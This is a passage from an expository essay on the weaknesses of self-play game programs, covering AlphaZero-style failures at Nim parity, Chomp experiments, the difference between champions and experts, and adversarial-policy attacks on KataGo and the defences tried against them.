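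Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value output correctly identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is what guessing would achieve. The policy output also got worse as heaps were added, and was barely better than random with seven. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess.

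More search didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The network gave a different move a probability of 97.4%, and more than 4 million simulations did not correct the error. The value output had rated the position after that move as lost, but the search still almost never visited the winning move.

Two further experiments tested whether parity was the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. On the five-heap board, the tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network did. This suggests that the problem was in the network, since the self-play method was the same. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy in this game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within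 ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence, because the change made the game easier in every way, not only by removing parity.

Zhou and Riis tested one type of network, which reads the heaps in order although their order doesn't matter. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that AlphaZero's method must fail at Nim. They expect other impartial games to be hard too, because every position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim heap. Square Chomp boards are an exception, at least in games from the normal starting position.

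Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and weights on a fixed scale, cannot compute parity for inputs of every size. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, so it can't by itself explain the results above. Riis also suggests showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. If a player has just made every column even, it only needs to see what the opponent changed to make them all even again. In a supervised test with 20 heaps, a network learned to do this when it saw both positions, but had low accuracy when it saw only the current one.

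The same idea didn't work in Chomp. When Kong and colleagues gave their self-play program the three latest positions, its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9-by-10 board and hardly changed on the larger one. They point out that a move in Chomp can remove a large area, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple correction as it does in Nim.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish between two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert chooses an optimal move in every position that can arise, which is perfect play.

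Nim gives an extreme example of the difference. In a game that starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move removes one counter, so the first player cannot make a mistake after that. A program can therefore become a champion by memorizing a single move. An expert would also have to take into account the parity of the number of single heaps, because if there are 57, the winning move is to take just one counter from the larger heap, and taking both loses.

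### The attacks on KataGo

Nobody has an oracle for full-size Go, but an otherwise weak player can also reveal a strong program's errors by repeatedly beating it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo's network. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies.

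The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. It could still win when KataGo searched with 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The adversary starts the attack by letting KataGo surround a group of stones. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't recognize the danger, and it loses the whole ring.

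KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked well against the original attack. By May 2023, a KataGo network playing without search beat the first adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries to test this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and the network learned to defend. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded. One result, for the December 2023 network, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

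| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
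| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level, so all of these settings are demanding. The increase from 27% to 56% shows that the defence was still incomplete. It doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training.

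Most of the new attacks used the same basic idea with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human, but the defended networks often failed to apply what they had learned to the new versions. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. One adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. At 512 visits per move, KataGo lost 91% of those games.

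The transformer's defeats suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that neither side expects to matter. Their experiments don't establish this. They didn't train a strong Go network without self-play, which would be a useful comparison.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo is still improving through further training, according to the notes for a 2026 release. It is unclear how well its current networks would resist a newly trained adversary.

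### What a rating leaves out

The Elo formula cannot describe these results. Winning 97% of games against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. Yet the original adversary loses to amateur players, whom KataGo beats easily. Because Elo gives each player a single rating, it cannot place KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the adversary, and the adversary above KataGo.

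A rating averages results against the opponents a program has met, and training can overlook the same positions those opponents avoid. If neither side builds large rings of stones in self-play, misjudging them loses no games there, and the program's rating can keep rising. In terms of the performance difference lemma, an adversary changes which positions the program reaches, so an error that used to add almost nothing to the sum now decides most games.

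### When strong play is enough

A reasonable reply is that DeepMind never promised perfect play. Zhou and Riis themselves point out that AlphaZero was meant to win games from the normal starting position, and a program can do that without understanding positions it would never allow. KataGo's trouble with rings hardly matters to most users, because ordinary opponents don't build them. Removing the weakness may also make a program weaker in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues used an adversary in 18% of their defensive training games, and they were more willing than KataGo's developer to accept some loss of ordinary strength.

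The reply is less convincing if it means that these programs are at least champions. A champion has to succeed against any opponent, and the adversaries beat KataGo in games that begin normally. The Connect Four programs didn't meet that standard either, since they made errors in every game they played against themselves. Even the Chomp program that played 60 error-free games had played them only against itself. A different opponent might have led it into positions like the six random ones where it chose a losing move.
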